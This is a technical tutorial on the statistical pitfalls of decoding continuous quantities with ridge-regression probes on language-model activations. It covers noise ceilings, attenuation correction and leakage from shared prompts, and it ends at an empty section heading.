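# Statistical pitfalls in decoding continuous magnitudes from hidden activations

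## What it means to read a number from a network's activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Between input and output, it produces thousands of unlabeled intermediate numbers. To find out what information those numbers contain, researchers often fit a regression to them. They collect a few thousand inputs, pair each with a known quantity, such as the birth year of the person the input names, and check whether a weighted sum of the internal numbers comes close to that quantity on inputs that weren't used to fit the regression. This is usually called decoding or probing.

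Fitting a decoder takes a few lines of code, but interpreting its score is harder because the score depends on the network and on how the researcher measured the quantity, split the data and chose a metric. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a raw score has no fixed meaning because a 0.6 may reflect only information already present in the input text, and the same 0.6 can mean something else on other data.

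### From prompts to a table of activations

Most recent work of this kind concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, sometimes single digits) and assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers. In Llama-2-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters that turns up often in this literature, $d$ is 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to every vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

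$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$. The FFN term comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The MHA term comes from attention, the component that moves information between positions. It moves information forward only: attention at a given position draws on that position and all preceding ones, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out. So the vector at the last word of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence, while the vector at the first word can carry nothing about what follows.

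An *activation* is the vector at one layer and one token position for one input. To build a dataset, the researcher fixes a layer and a position, runs $n$ prompts through the network and saves one activation per prompt. This gives a table $A$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, plus a separate column $y$ holding the *target*, the number the regression has to predict for each row. Each choice of layer and position gives a different table. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) uses prompts that contain number sequences. It decodes the first difference in the sequence from activations at the 27th token and the final number from activations at the 57th, with 4,500 rows for fitting, 500 for testing and 4,096 columns.

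### Where the target values come from

The value that a model places on an option has to come from the model's own choices, since no reference work lists it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described two states of the world in a prompt, asked the model to answer "A" or "B", and repeated the question with the options swapped. From many such choices they fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives every option $i$ a normal distribution with mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$. The probability of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ is then

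$$p_{ij} = \Phi(z_{ij}), \qquad z_{ij} = \frac{m_i - m_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2 + s_j^2}}$$

with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted means are the utilities, and they can serve as targets for a probe. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, likewise turned pairwise choices into one utility per task.

Numbers in the prompt are much easier to study, because the researcher put them there. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) generated addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits and tried to decode each number from the activation at its last digit.

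For facts about the world, the targets come from databases. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, took the coordinates of places, and the dates of people, artworks and headlines, from public datasets. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, took birth years from Wikidata and used the true year rather than the year the model would output, so if the network has stored the wrong year for someone, a perfect readout of that year still counts as an error.

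A made-up case is handy for checking the arithmetic. Take the integers from 0 to 999, write each with three digits (7 becomes 007), and suppose that every digit is its own token. With hundreds digit $a$, tens digit $b$ and units digit $c$, the target is

$$y = 100a + 10b + c$$

The 1,000 prompts give 1,000 rows; let $d$ be 4,096. The activation has to come from the last digit, because at the first digit it can depend on $a$ but not on $b$ or $c$. Zhu and colleagues describe the same pattern in a real model, where the activation at the "3" in "1234" encodes 123. The targets have a mean of 499.5, a standard deviation of about 289, and no measurement error.

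They are also sitting in plain view in the input. If the activation contains the three digits in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, a regression can reassemble the number with weights of 100, 10 and 1, whether or not the network represents it as a quantity anywhere. (The set-up does not fit every model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) studies models in which each number from 0 to 999 is a single token, and there the digits have no positions of their own.)

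### The probe and its penalty

A *regression probe* is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict the target from activations while the network itself stays fixed. For an activation $a_i$ in row $i$ the linear version predicts

$$\hat y_i = w^\top a_i + b$$

with one weight per column and an intercept $b$. Ordinary least squares picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the sum of squared errors. Ridge regression, the usual choice here, adds a *ridge penalty* on the size of the weights:

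$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - w^\top a_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The penalty does not apply to the intercept. With the mean subtracted from each column of $A$ and from $y$, the solution is $w = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top y$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

What λ does is easier to see one direction at a time. Emneby and colleagues rewrite the problem in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, second most and so on. The probe's weight along such a direction $v$ is

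$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(v,y)}{\mathrm{var}(v) + \lambda/n}$$

When λ is zero, the weight for a direction along which the activations hardly vary has a tiny denominator, so even a small accidental covariance with the target makes the weight enormous. A positive λ keeps the denominator from falling below $\lambda/n$, and it barely changes the weight where the variance is much larger than $\lambda/n$.

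The formula also shows why λ values from different papers can't be compared directly. Zhu and colleagues fixed λ at 0.1. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which re-examined several decoding results, searched from 0.01 to 1,000 for most of its data. Emneby and colleagues used 10,000 for one of their probes. With their 8,000 rows, that adds 1.25 to each variance, which could be large or small depending on the units of the activations.

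### Training, validation and test data

In the three-digit case, the table has 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns. With more columns than rows, an unpenalised linear probe can normally match any list of targets exactly on the rows used to fit it, even random numbers, so a perfect score on those rows is no evidence that the activations encode the number.

An unpenalised probe can still overfit when the data have more rows than columns. Emneby and colleagues rescaled their birth years to a variance of one, so always guessing the mean gives a mean squared error of about 1. Their unpenalised probe, fitted to 80% of the 8,000 prompts, had an error of 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the remaining 20%. A ridge probe had errors of 0.27 and 0.28, so it did much worse on the training prompts but better on the new ones.

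So the rows need to be split into three sets. The probe learns its weights from the *training* data. Researchers use the *validation* data to choose settings such as λ, the layer and the token position, and use the *test* data only once, for the final score. *Cross-validation*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, explains that without a separate validation set, a researcher who adjusts settings until the test score peaks lets knowledge of the test set leak into the model. Gilg and colleagues used 4,000 tasks for fitting, 1,000 for choosing λ and 1,000 for the test.

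When data are scarce, *k-fold cross-validation* lets the researcher choose λ using the training rows, without setting aside a separate validation set. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 integers go into the test set. With $k = 5$, the researcher splits the remaining 800 into five folds of 160, fits the probe on four folds with a given λ, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been held out once. The score for that λ is the average of the five scores. After trying every candidate, the researcher refits the probe on all 800 rows with the best λ and only then evaluates it on the test set. Ridge regression also has a shortcut for the extreme case in which every fold is a single row, and Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ that way. Any data preparation should also be based only on the training rows, including the means and standard deviations used to rescale columns.

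### The scores

Write $y_i$ for the true values in the test set, $\hat y_i$ for the decoded ones, and a bar for a mean. $R^2$ is one minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

A perfect probe gets an R² of 1. Despite its name, R² can be negative on held-out data. In an example from scikit-learn's *r2_score* where the true values are 1, 2 and 3, predicting 2, 2 and 2 scores 0, and predicting 3, 2 and 1 scores −3.

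Pearson correlation measures how closely the points $(y_i, \hat y_i)$ follow a straight line with any positive or negative slope, on a scale from −1 to 1:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})^2}}$$

*Rank correlation* (Spearman's) is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it compares only the order of decoded and true values. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs of items that the decoded values put in the right order. Random guessing scores one half on average.

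$R^2$ is close to $r^2$ when the decoded values have the same mean as the true values and a standard deviation about $r$ times as large. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 and an $R^2$ of 0.51 for numerals in the text of scientific papers, which is consistent with this relationship because 0.71 squared is 0.50. The same kind of probe reached an $R^2$ above 0.998 on synthetic numerals, so its accuracy depended very much on the type of text.

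### Why a number is harder to handle than a yes or no

Probing habits come mostly from work on yes/no targets, such as whether a statement is true. Gurnee and Tegmark noted in 2023 that the evidence for linear features almost always concerned binary or categorical features, and according to Emneby and colleagues, most probing in practice still uses logistic regression, the standard tool for yes/no targets. With a continuous target, researchers must make decisions that they mostly don't face with a yes/no target.

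The scale of the target affects which errors count most. When raw values range from two to ten digits, a 1% error on a ten-digit number is larger than any plausible error on a two-digit one, and squaring the errors makes the imbalance far worse. Zhu and colleagues therefore decoded $\log_2$ of each number, so the "linearly" in their title describes the map from the activation to the logarithm. Garg took the logarithm of a target for a similar reason, which changed its skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a symmetric distribution, from 3.9 to −0.6. Researchers disagree about which scale matches the network's own representation. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) contrasts earlier work that found a logarithmic layout with work that found a linear one, and argues that the two are compatible because a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over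 short stretches. Utilities have no natural scale, because adding a constant to every mean in the Thurstonian model, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive factor, leaves every choice probability unchanged.

Even once the scale is settled, $R^2$ depends on the spread of the targets. A probe that is typically off by 29 has an $R^2$ of 0.99 on the integers from 0 to 999. With the same typical error on only the integers from 400 to 499, its $R^2$ falls to roughly zero, because the standard deviation of those integers is itself about 29.

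The numbers a probe is trained to predict can also contain measurement noise. Yes/no labels may be wrong for only a few examples, but a utility estimated from a limited number of choices is slightly off for almost every option. No probe can be expected to predict the part of the estimate that would change if the researcher asked the model again. Birth years have much less of this noise, and integers in a prompt have none.

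Different scores can support different conclusions about whether a probe works. Zhu and colleagues obtained very high $R^2$ and Pearson correlations, yet at every layer fewer than half of the decoded numbers were within 1% of the true one. The logarithmic scale explains much of the gap. Their targets run from about 3 to 33 in $\log_2$ units, and a 1% error is about 0.014 units, so a probe that typically misses by 7% can still have an $R^2$ above 0.999. That precision is fine for judging whether the activations contain a number's rough size, but poor for explaining exact addition.

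None of these scores can establish that the network uses the number. Testing that requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. Zhu and colleagues could decode an input number at every later token, but when they replaced the activations at tokens outside the numbers with activations from a run on a different number, the model's answer barely changed. Emneby and colleagues ran a related test on their unpenalised birth-year probe. Swapping the activations' component along the probe's direction between two people had almost no effect on the model's output.

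### The order of work

Decoding a number well depends mostly on taking the steps in order, because a mistake in an early step can go unnoticed in all the later ones.

| Step | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Measure the target | How much of the variation in these numbers would survive a second measurement? |
| Split the data | Are the test rows new in the respect that the claim is about? |
| Fit the probe | Which λ, layer and position do the training and validation rows favour, and how far do the decoded values shrink toward the average? |
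| Score it | How close are the decoded values, in the sense (exact size or mere order) that the claim needs? |
| Run controls | What does the same procedure score when there is nothing to find? |
| Compare with baselines | How much of the score would an untrained network, or the input text alone, deliver? |

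## Noise in the target and in the activations

Measurement noise in the target lowers a probe's score even if the activations contain the true value exactly. A low score caused by a noisy target looks much like one caused by a weak representation, so it helps to measure the noise before fitting the probe.

### Measuring the target twice

Write each measured value as $y = t + e$, where $t$ is the value that the average of many repeats would settle on, and $e$ is an error that averages zero and is unrelated to $t$. *Reliability* is the share of the measured variance that is not error:

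$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{var}(t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)+\mathrm{var}(e)}$$

We can't observe $t$, but we can estimate ρ from two independent measurements, $y_1 = t + e_1$ and $y_2 = t + e_2$. Because the errors are uncorrelated with each other and with $t$, the covariance of $y_1$ and $y_2$ is $\mathrm{var}(t)$. Each measurement has variance $\mathrm{var}(t)+\mathrm{var}(e)$, so their correlation across items is ρ.

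The two runs must be independent. At temperature zero, where a language model always outputs its most probable token, asking the same question twice gives the same answer and a correlation of 1, which doesn't measure the noise. A proper repeat uses new random samples. It should also vary the wording and the order of the options if the researcher considers them irrelevant. For utilities fitted to pairwise choices, like those of Gilg and colleagues, a repeat means collecting new choices and refitting the utilities from scratch.

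Averaging $k$ repeats divides the error variance by $k$ and leaves $\mathrm{var}(t)$ alone. The reliability of the average is therefore

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. *Spearman Brown* recounts that Charles Spearman and Brown published it separately in 1910. A target with a reliability of 0.5 reaches $2/2.5 = 0.8$ with four repeats. The last column below gives the correlation a probe would show if its correlation with $t$ were 0.80; the derivation follows further down.

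| Repeats averaged | Reliability | Highest possible correlation | Observed correlation when the true one is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

A researcher who already has many measurements per item can split them at random into two halves, correlate the half-averages to get $r$, and apply the formula with $k = 2$, which gives a reliability of $2r/(1+r)$. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) does this for the effect of irrelevant context on a model's performance on each question, estimated from 20 trials with the context in the prompt and 20 without. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the halves correlated at 0.73 on average, which gives a reliability of about 0.84 for the full set of trials. On HLE, a much harder question set, they correlated at 0.50, which gives a reliability of about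 0.67.

If the measurements are ratings, the intraclass correlation estimates their reliability by comparing the variance between items with the variance within them. It assumes every item has the same number of ratings. *SCRIBE* (2026) had between 8 and 20 human ratings per item, so it drew eight ratings per item and averaged the results over many draws. A separate split-half estimate gave the same ceilings to within 0.005.

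Sometimes the error variance can be calculated from theory, without a second run. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained some of their probes on rollout rates. They cut off a model's reasoning partway, had the model continue from there several times, and recorded the fraction of continuations that reached the correct answer. Most of these rates come from 4, 8 or 16 continuations. With $K$ continuations and a true success rate $p$, the error variance is $p(1-p)/K$. A true rate of 0.5 measured with eight continuations has a standard error of 0.18, and a true rate of 0.2 measured with four has a 41% chance of being recorded as zero.

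How much this noise matters depends on how widely the true rates vary. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance would be $1/12$ and the average error variance $1/(6K)$, so the reliability would be $K/(K+2)$. That is 0.67 with four continuations, 0.80 with eight and 0.89 with sixteen.

The same subtraction works for averages of ratings. For one set of images, *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) had only each image's mean rating, standard deviation and number of raters. It estimated the error variance of each mean as the squared standard deviation divided by the number of raters, subtracted the average of these from the variance of the means, and divided the result by the variance of the means. This method accounts only for noise from variation among raters, so it would miss, for example, a change in everyone's ratings caused by a different wording of the question.

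### What noise in the target does to a score

Let $f$ be the decoded value for a test item. The error in the test target is unrelated to $f$, so $\mathrm{cov}(f,y) = \mathrm{cov}(f,t)$. The noise affects only the standard deviation of $y$, which is in the denominator of the correlation:

$$r(f,y) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(f,t)}{\mathrm{sd}(f)\,\mathrm{sd}(y)} = r(f,t)\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(t)}{\mathrm{sd}(y)} = r(f,t)\sqrt{\rho}$$

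This effect is called *attenuation*. If the decoded values correlate at 0.80 with $t$ and the target's reliability $\rho$ is 0.81, the observed correlation is $0.80 \times \sqrt{0.81} = 0.72$. Even a perfect probe, with $f = t$ for every item, would reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{\rho} = 0.90$, which is the *noise ceiling* for correlations.

For $R^2$ the ceiling is ρ itself. A perfect probe still has a mean squared error of $\mathrm{var}(e)$, and dividing this by $\mathrm{var}(y)$ gives $1-\rho$, so $R^2 = \rho$. More generally, the target's error adds $\mathrm{var}(e)$ to any probe's mean squared error, and a little algebra gives

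$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = \rho\, R^2_{\text{true}}$$

In the example, a probe whose $R^2$ against $t$ is 0.64 would show an $R^2$ of 0.52.

Adding test items doesn't correct for noise in the test targets. Udny Yule pointed out in his textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* that increasing the number of observations does not reduce the gap between the observed and the true correlation. Noise in the training targets is less harmful because it makes the probe's weights less precise without biasing them, so more training rows can make up for it. A researcher who can collect only a limited number of repeats should therefore use most of them on the test items, and calculate the ceiling from the reliability of the test targets.

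If two halves of the data correlate at ρ, a noise-free prediction can correlate with either half at up to roughly $\sqrt{\rho}$. This limit is higher than ρ because both halves are noisy, and it is easy to use ρ by mistake. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) gives an example. For differences between ideological groups, the two halves of a survey sample correlated at 0.35 across questions, while a language model's predictions correlated at 0.47 with a half-sample. The predictions could exceed 0.35 because the limit for a noise-free prediction was roughly $\sqrt{0.35} = 0.59$.

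*Visual Affect Analysis* treats the split-half correlation as the limit on model performance. In one of its image sets, two halves of the raters correlated at only 0.69 on arousal (how stirring the image is). For a model compared with the average over all raters, the reliability is $2(0.69)/1.69 = 0.82$ and the ceiling is its square root, 0.90. The best model scored well below even the lower limit on arousal, and the paper concluded that label noise alone couldn't explain the gap. The higher ceiling strengthens that conclusion.

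Using "noise ceiling" to mean human performance causes a related confusion. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) computes one ceiling by correlating each rater with the consensus of the others, and another from the reliability of the average rating. A model can beat a typical rater and still fall far short of the best attainable correlation.

Studies that predict brain recordings routinely use noise ceilings, since the targets are obviously noisy. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) fitted ridge regressions from the features of 162 vision models to responses recorded in the visual cortex of two monkeys. The median ceilings were correlations of 0.71 in the first monkey and 0.83 in the second, so an $R^2$ of 0.45 would be close to the maximum for a typical recording in the first and about two thirds of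 it in the second. The analysis had already dropped every channel with a reliability of 0.3 or less, so its results describe only the more reliable channels, which were 157 of 320 in one monkey and 141 of 256 in the other.

Low scores from language models should also be judged against the noise in the target. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had two models play betting games and predicted indicators of risky betting from features of their hidden states. The $R^2$ values ranged from −0.02 to 0.31. Whether an $R^2$ of 0.11 is good depends on the share of the indicator's variance that would repeat if the model faced the same round again. The probe would capture about 73% of the repeatable variance if that share were 0.15, but only about 12% if it were 0.9.

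Before fitting the probe, Lee and colleagues also removed from each indicator whatever the player's balance and the round number could predict. This is a sensible precaution, but it lowers the ceiling on probe performance because it removes reproducible variance and leaves the noise. Suppose a target has a reliability of 0.8 and these variables account for half of its total variance. That leaves 0.3 of the original variance as signal and 0.2 as noise, so the adjusted target has a reliability of 0.6. The ceiling therefore has to be calculated from the reliability of the adjusted values.

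### Noise in the activations of a deterministic network

Both the target and the activations can be noisy. A network with fixed weights gives the same activation for the same prompt every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. But activations vary between prompts for reasons unrelated to the magnitude, such as the template around a number or the phrasing of a question. For a probe decoding the magnitude, this variation works like measurement error in the predictor.

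Noise in a predictor affects the slope of a regression, which noise in the target leaves alone. *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the classical result. If the true predictor is $x$ and the researcher observes $x + u$, with $u$ unrelated to $x$ and to the outcome, the fitted slope is

$$\beta_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x+u,\,y)}{\mathrm{var}(x+u)} = \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{var}(x)}{\mathrm{var}(x)+\mathrm{var}(u)}$$

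The numerator stays the same, and the denominator grows by the variance of the noise.

In the simplest case, the activation has one dimension. Let $a = t + g$, where $t$ is the magnitude, measured without error, and $g$ is an offset that depends only on the template. Suppose that $t$ and $g$ have mean zero, are uncorrelated, and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. Regressing $t$ on $a$ then gives a slope of $\sigma^2/(2\sigma^2) = 1/2$, whereas the slope would be 1 without the offset.

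Now test the probe on prompts that all use one template, whose offset happens to be zero. The decoded value is $t/2$, which is a perfect straight-line function of $t$, so the correlation is 1. The error is also $t/2$, so the mean squared error is $\sigma^2/4$ and $R^2$ is 0.75. With the integers from 0 to 999, such a probe would decode 900 as about 700 and 100 as about 300. (Decoded values shrink toward the average for other reasons as well.)

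With any other template the decoded values all shift by half its offset $g_0$, and

$$R^2 = 0.75 - \frac{g_0^2}{4\sigma^2}$$

The correlation is still 1, but $R^2$ is 0.50 for a template one standard deviation from the average and −0.25 for a template two standard deviations away. On test data that mix all the templates, the correlation is 0.71 and $R^2$ is 0.50.

A slope of 0.5 is best for prompts like the training prompts, which mix templates, but it is too small for prompts that share one template. Doubling the slope to 1 passes the full template offset into the decoded values and reduces $R^2$ to zero on the mixed templates. *Regression dilution bias* (Berglund, 2012) also describes situations in which correcting a slope is not appropriate. A researcher who wants to know how an activation changes with the magnitude has reason to correct the slope, but one who wants the most accurate predictions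 on the same mix of prompts should not.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so a probe can cancel some of the template variation. If a second dimension contains only the template offset, $a_2 = g$, then weights of 1 and −1 give $a - a_2 = t$ exactly. If the second dimension contains the offset plus unrelated noise of equal variance, the probe can remove half of the offset's variance. Compared with a probe that uses $a$ alone, the weight on $a$ rises from $1/2$ to $2/3$, and $R^2$ on the mixed templates rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

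The probe can learn this only from training data in which the template varies. If every training prompt uses the same template, $g$ is constant, and nothing in the data shows which direction to subtract. A strong ridge penalty can also prevent the cancellation when the direction containing the offset has little variance.

With many dimensions, the direction of the effect is hard to predict, because random error in a regression with more than one predictor can weaken an association, exaggerate it or leave it unchanged (*Random measurement error*). Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) found exaggerated associations in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*. They put a person's answers to one questionnaire into a prompt, used ridge regression to decode the person's answers to other questionnaires from the activations, and compared the correlations between decoded traits with those in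 human data. The decoded correlations were 1.38 to 1.77 times as steep as the human ones.

To see how much of this came from the method, they built artificial activations from scores with known correlations and added random noise. The recovered correlations were at most about 11% too steep when the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, and 39% to 56% too steep when it was a tenth as strong. Noise that would flatten the slope of a simple regression instead made the decoded traits look more closely related than they were.

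A researcher can check for template noise fairly easily by running each item through several templates and comparing the decoded values for the same item. A constant shift between templates lowers $R^2$ but can't change the order of items within a template, while differences that vary from item to item disrupt the order too. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) estimates separate variance components for the model, the prompt, the item and their combinations in ratings by language models, and the same kind of breakdown works for decoded values.

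Averaging each item's activations over several templates also reduces the noise, by the same arithmetic as averaging a target. In the one-dimensional example, averaging four templates with unrelated offsets raises the slope from 0.5 to 0.8. But the result then applies to averaged activations, which won't be available to a probe meant to monitor single prompts.

### Correcting for attenuation

If noise lowers a correlation by a known factor, it seems natural to divide by that factor. Spearman proposed this in 1904, in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things*. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, credits him with both the correction and the way to obtain the reliability it needs. For two noisy measurements $x$ and $y$,

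$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}}$$

In a later defence of the method, Spearman (1910) argued that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on the quality of the measurements as on the things measured.

For a probe, only the target's reliability belongs in the formula. With a reliability of 0.81, an observed correlation of 0.72 becomes $0.72/\sqrt{0.81} = 0.80$, and an observed $R^2$ of 0.52 becomes $0.52/0.81 = 0.64$. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) combines the reliability of human ratings with the agreement between separately trained copies of a vision model. That makes sense for testing whether people and an architecture share an underlying pattern, but it would overcorrect a probe's score, because the score should count errors in the decoded values.

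The correction can also rule out noise as the explanation for a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* compared which questions were affected by irrelevant context in different models and found almost no correlation. With reliabilities of at least 0.75, a true correlation of 0.30 would have shown up as 0.22 or more, so noise alone couldn't account for correlations near zero.

But the correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimate, which counts any error the repeats share as signal. Suppose 60% of a target's variance comes from the value a model assigns to an option, 20% from an effect of the wording, and 20% from random sampling. Two runs with the same wording would correlate at 0.8, although only 60% of the variance comes from the value the researcher wanted to measure. A probe that decodes the value perfectly would correlate with the target at 0.77, below the apparent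 ceiling of 0.89, and a probe that also decodes the wording effect would score higher.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) shows how much it can matter whether noise is estimated by repeating the sampling or the training. It predicts how much a model improves on each problem during reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts per problem, random sampling accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variance in a single run's improvements. The noise ceiling across independent training runs was still only about 0.9, because the runs differed in which problems they improved. Repeated sampling from one trained model would have missed those differences.

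The target and the activations can also share errors. If the same prompts are used to measure the target and extract the activations, a quirk of a prompt can affect both, and predicting that noise raises the probe's score. Garg avoided this in an analysis of gene activity in single cells by estimating the target from a random half of the cells and taking the network's inputs from the other half. For language models, the equivalent is to measure the target with one set of prompts and extract activations from another.

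When the estimated reliability is too low, the correction goes too far. If the 0.81 in the example had come out as 0.49, the corrected correlation would be $0.72/0.70 = 1.03$, which is impossible for a true correlation. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, includes the advice to report such a value as 1.0, and Hsu and colleagues likewise clipped corrected correlations that passed 1. Clipping keeps the number legal, but it also hides a sign that the reliability was wrong, so the unclipped value is worth reporting too. (Garg warns of a similar inflation when a researcher underestimates the ceiling set by the information in the input.)

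A common cause of inflated corrected correlations is using half-sample reliabilities without scaling them up to the full sample with the Spearman–Brown formula. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), which studies individual components of a network, corrects correlations without this step and describes the result as a diagnostic rather than a calibrated estimate. If both half-sample reliabilities were 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.40 would be corrected to 0.80. Scaling up would raise the reliabilities to 0.67 and bring the corrected correlation down to 0.60.

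In a study by Hsu and colleagues, the choice of reliability estimate reversed the conclusion. They wanted to know whether language models exaggerate the correlations between human traits, so they corrected the human correlations for noise and compared them with the models' correlations. They estimated reliability with Cronbach's α, which is based on how closely the questions within one questionnaire agree. α is unstable for traits measured with only two questions, and four such traits had values between 0.30 and 0.60.

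With all 16 traits included, the larger models' correlations were on average 0.79 times as steep as the corrected human ones, so the models seemed to understate the human pattern. When Hsu and colleagues kept only traits with an α of at least 0.80, the figure was 1.30, and with whole questionnaires it was 1.26, so the models seemed to exaggerate it. The last two figures are more believable because they are based on more believable reliability estimates. However, *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) found that a similar correction brought its own figure close to 1, and Hsu and colleagues suggest that differences in study design may explain part of the disagreement.

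Reliability also depends on which items are in the test. If the errors stay the same size, more varied items give higher reliability. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old testing manual, gives the example of a test whose reliability rises from 0.50 to 0.87 in a group with twice the spread. Rollout rates are less reliable when they cover a narrow range. With eight continuations, reliability is 0.80 for rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, but only 0.24 for rates spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, as a set of very hard problems might produce.

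Some kinds of items may also be harder to measure than others. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), the reliability of people's descriptions of words was 0.97 for concrete words and 0.91 for abstract ones. If a probe scores worse on one topic than another, part of the gap may come from noisier targets. A single reliability for the pooled data can't show this, so interpreting a score within one topic requires the reliability for that topic.

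Papers should therefore report both raw and corrected correlations, along with the reliability and what changed between repeats. Schumacker cites Muchinsky's 1996 review of the correction, which warns that corrected correlations are not directly comparable with uncorrected ones, are not suited to hypothesis tests, and are no substitute for precise measurement. Papers should also give an uncertainty range for the reliability. An estimate of 0.81 from 100 items measured twice has a 95% interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.87. With that interval, an observed correlation of 0.72 could correspond to a corrected value from 0.77 to 0.84, even before counting the uncertainty in the 0.72.

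The correction does not change which of two predictors scores higher. A probe and a simple baseline tested on the same items have the same target, so the researcher divides both scores by the same number. A probe with an $R^2$ of 0.40 still scores lower than a baseline with 0.45 after both are divided by 0.81.

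## Splitting the data when prompts, templates or items are shared

A test score should measure how a probe performs on new inputs. But most probing datasets contain groups of related rows, because researchers put each item into several prompts, ask several questions about each person or take many token positions from each text. A random split puts rows from the same group in both the training and the test data, so the test rows are only partly new.

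This is a common form of *leakage*, which occurs whenever information about the test items affects how the probe is fitted or chosen. Leakage usually raises a score and noise in the target lowers it, so the two together can produce an unremarkable score.

### How a probe recognises an item

Suppose a researcher wants to decode the value a model places on 500 options and writes ten paraphrases of each, which gives 5,000 rows. If the researcher splits the rows randomly into five folds, an average of 7.2 of the nine other paraphrases of a test row's option are in the training data. The chance that all nine are in the test fold, leaving none in the training data, is about $0.2^9$, or one in two million. Even with only two versions of each option, the other version is in the training data for about four test rows out of five.

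Paraphrases of one option mention the same things, so their activations are similar. With 4,096 columns and only 500 options, a linear probe can usually memorise one number per option during training and reproduce it for that option's paraphrases in the test set. It can do this even if the activations contain no information about the options' values, and it would do just as well if the researcher had assigned the values at random. A *grouped split* puts all ten paraphrases of an option in either the training set or the test set, so the memorised numbers don't help the probe on the test set.

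Some rows may even be exact duplicates. Because attention only moves information forward, two prompts that start with the same tokens have the same activations at every position before the first token that differs. In the earlier example of the integers from 0 to 999, each written with three digits (42 as 042), if a researcher uses the activation at the first digit by mistake, the 1,000 rows contain only ten distinct vectors, one per hundreds digit. A probe that memorises the average target for each vector (49.5 for the first hundred numbers, 149.5 for the next) gets an $R^2$ of 0.99 under a random split.

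*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a case of this in a classification task. One control compared two models fine-tuned on random data, so the probe should have done no better than guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. (AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) Its AUC was close to 1 because identical or nearly identical activation vectors appeared in both the training and the test folds. The fix was to group the duplicates. Checking the table for identical rows is quick and should be done before any split.

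Neighbouring positions in a text also share context. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave language models long sequences of letters generated by a random process with unobserved states. They used linear regression to decode the probability of each state given the letters so far. They fitted the regression on a random fifth of the last 5,000 positions in a 20,000-token sequence and tested it on the rest. With a split like that, about nine in ten test positions have a training position within five tokens.

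The leak was small in most cases. Balcells and colleagues got similar $R^2$ values when the training and test positions came from separate stretches of text and when they tested on sequences the probe had not seen. The exception was one of their four families of processes, at high values of its parameter. In general, recognising a neighbour helps a probe more when the target changes slowly from one position to the next.

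### How leakage can lower a score

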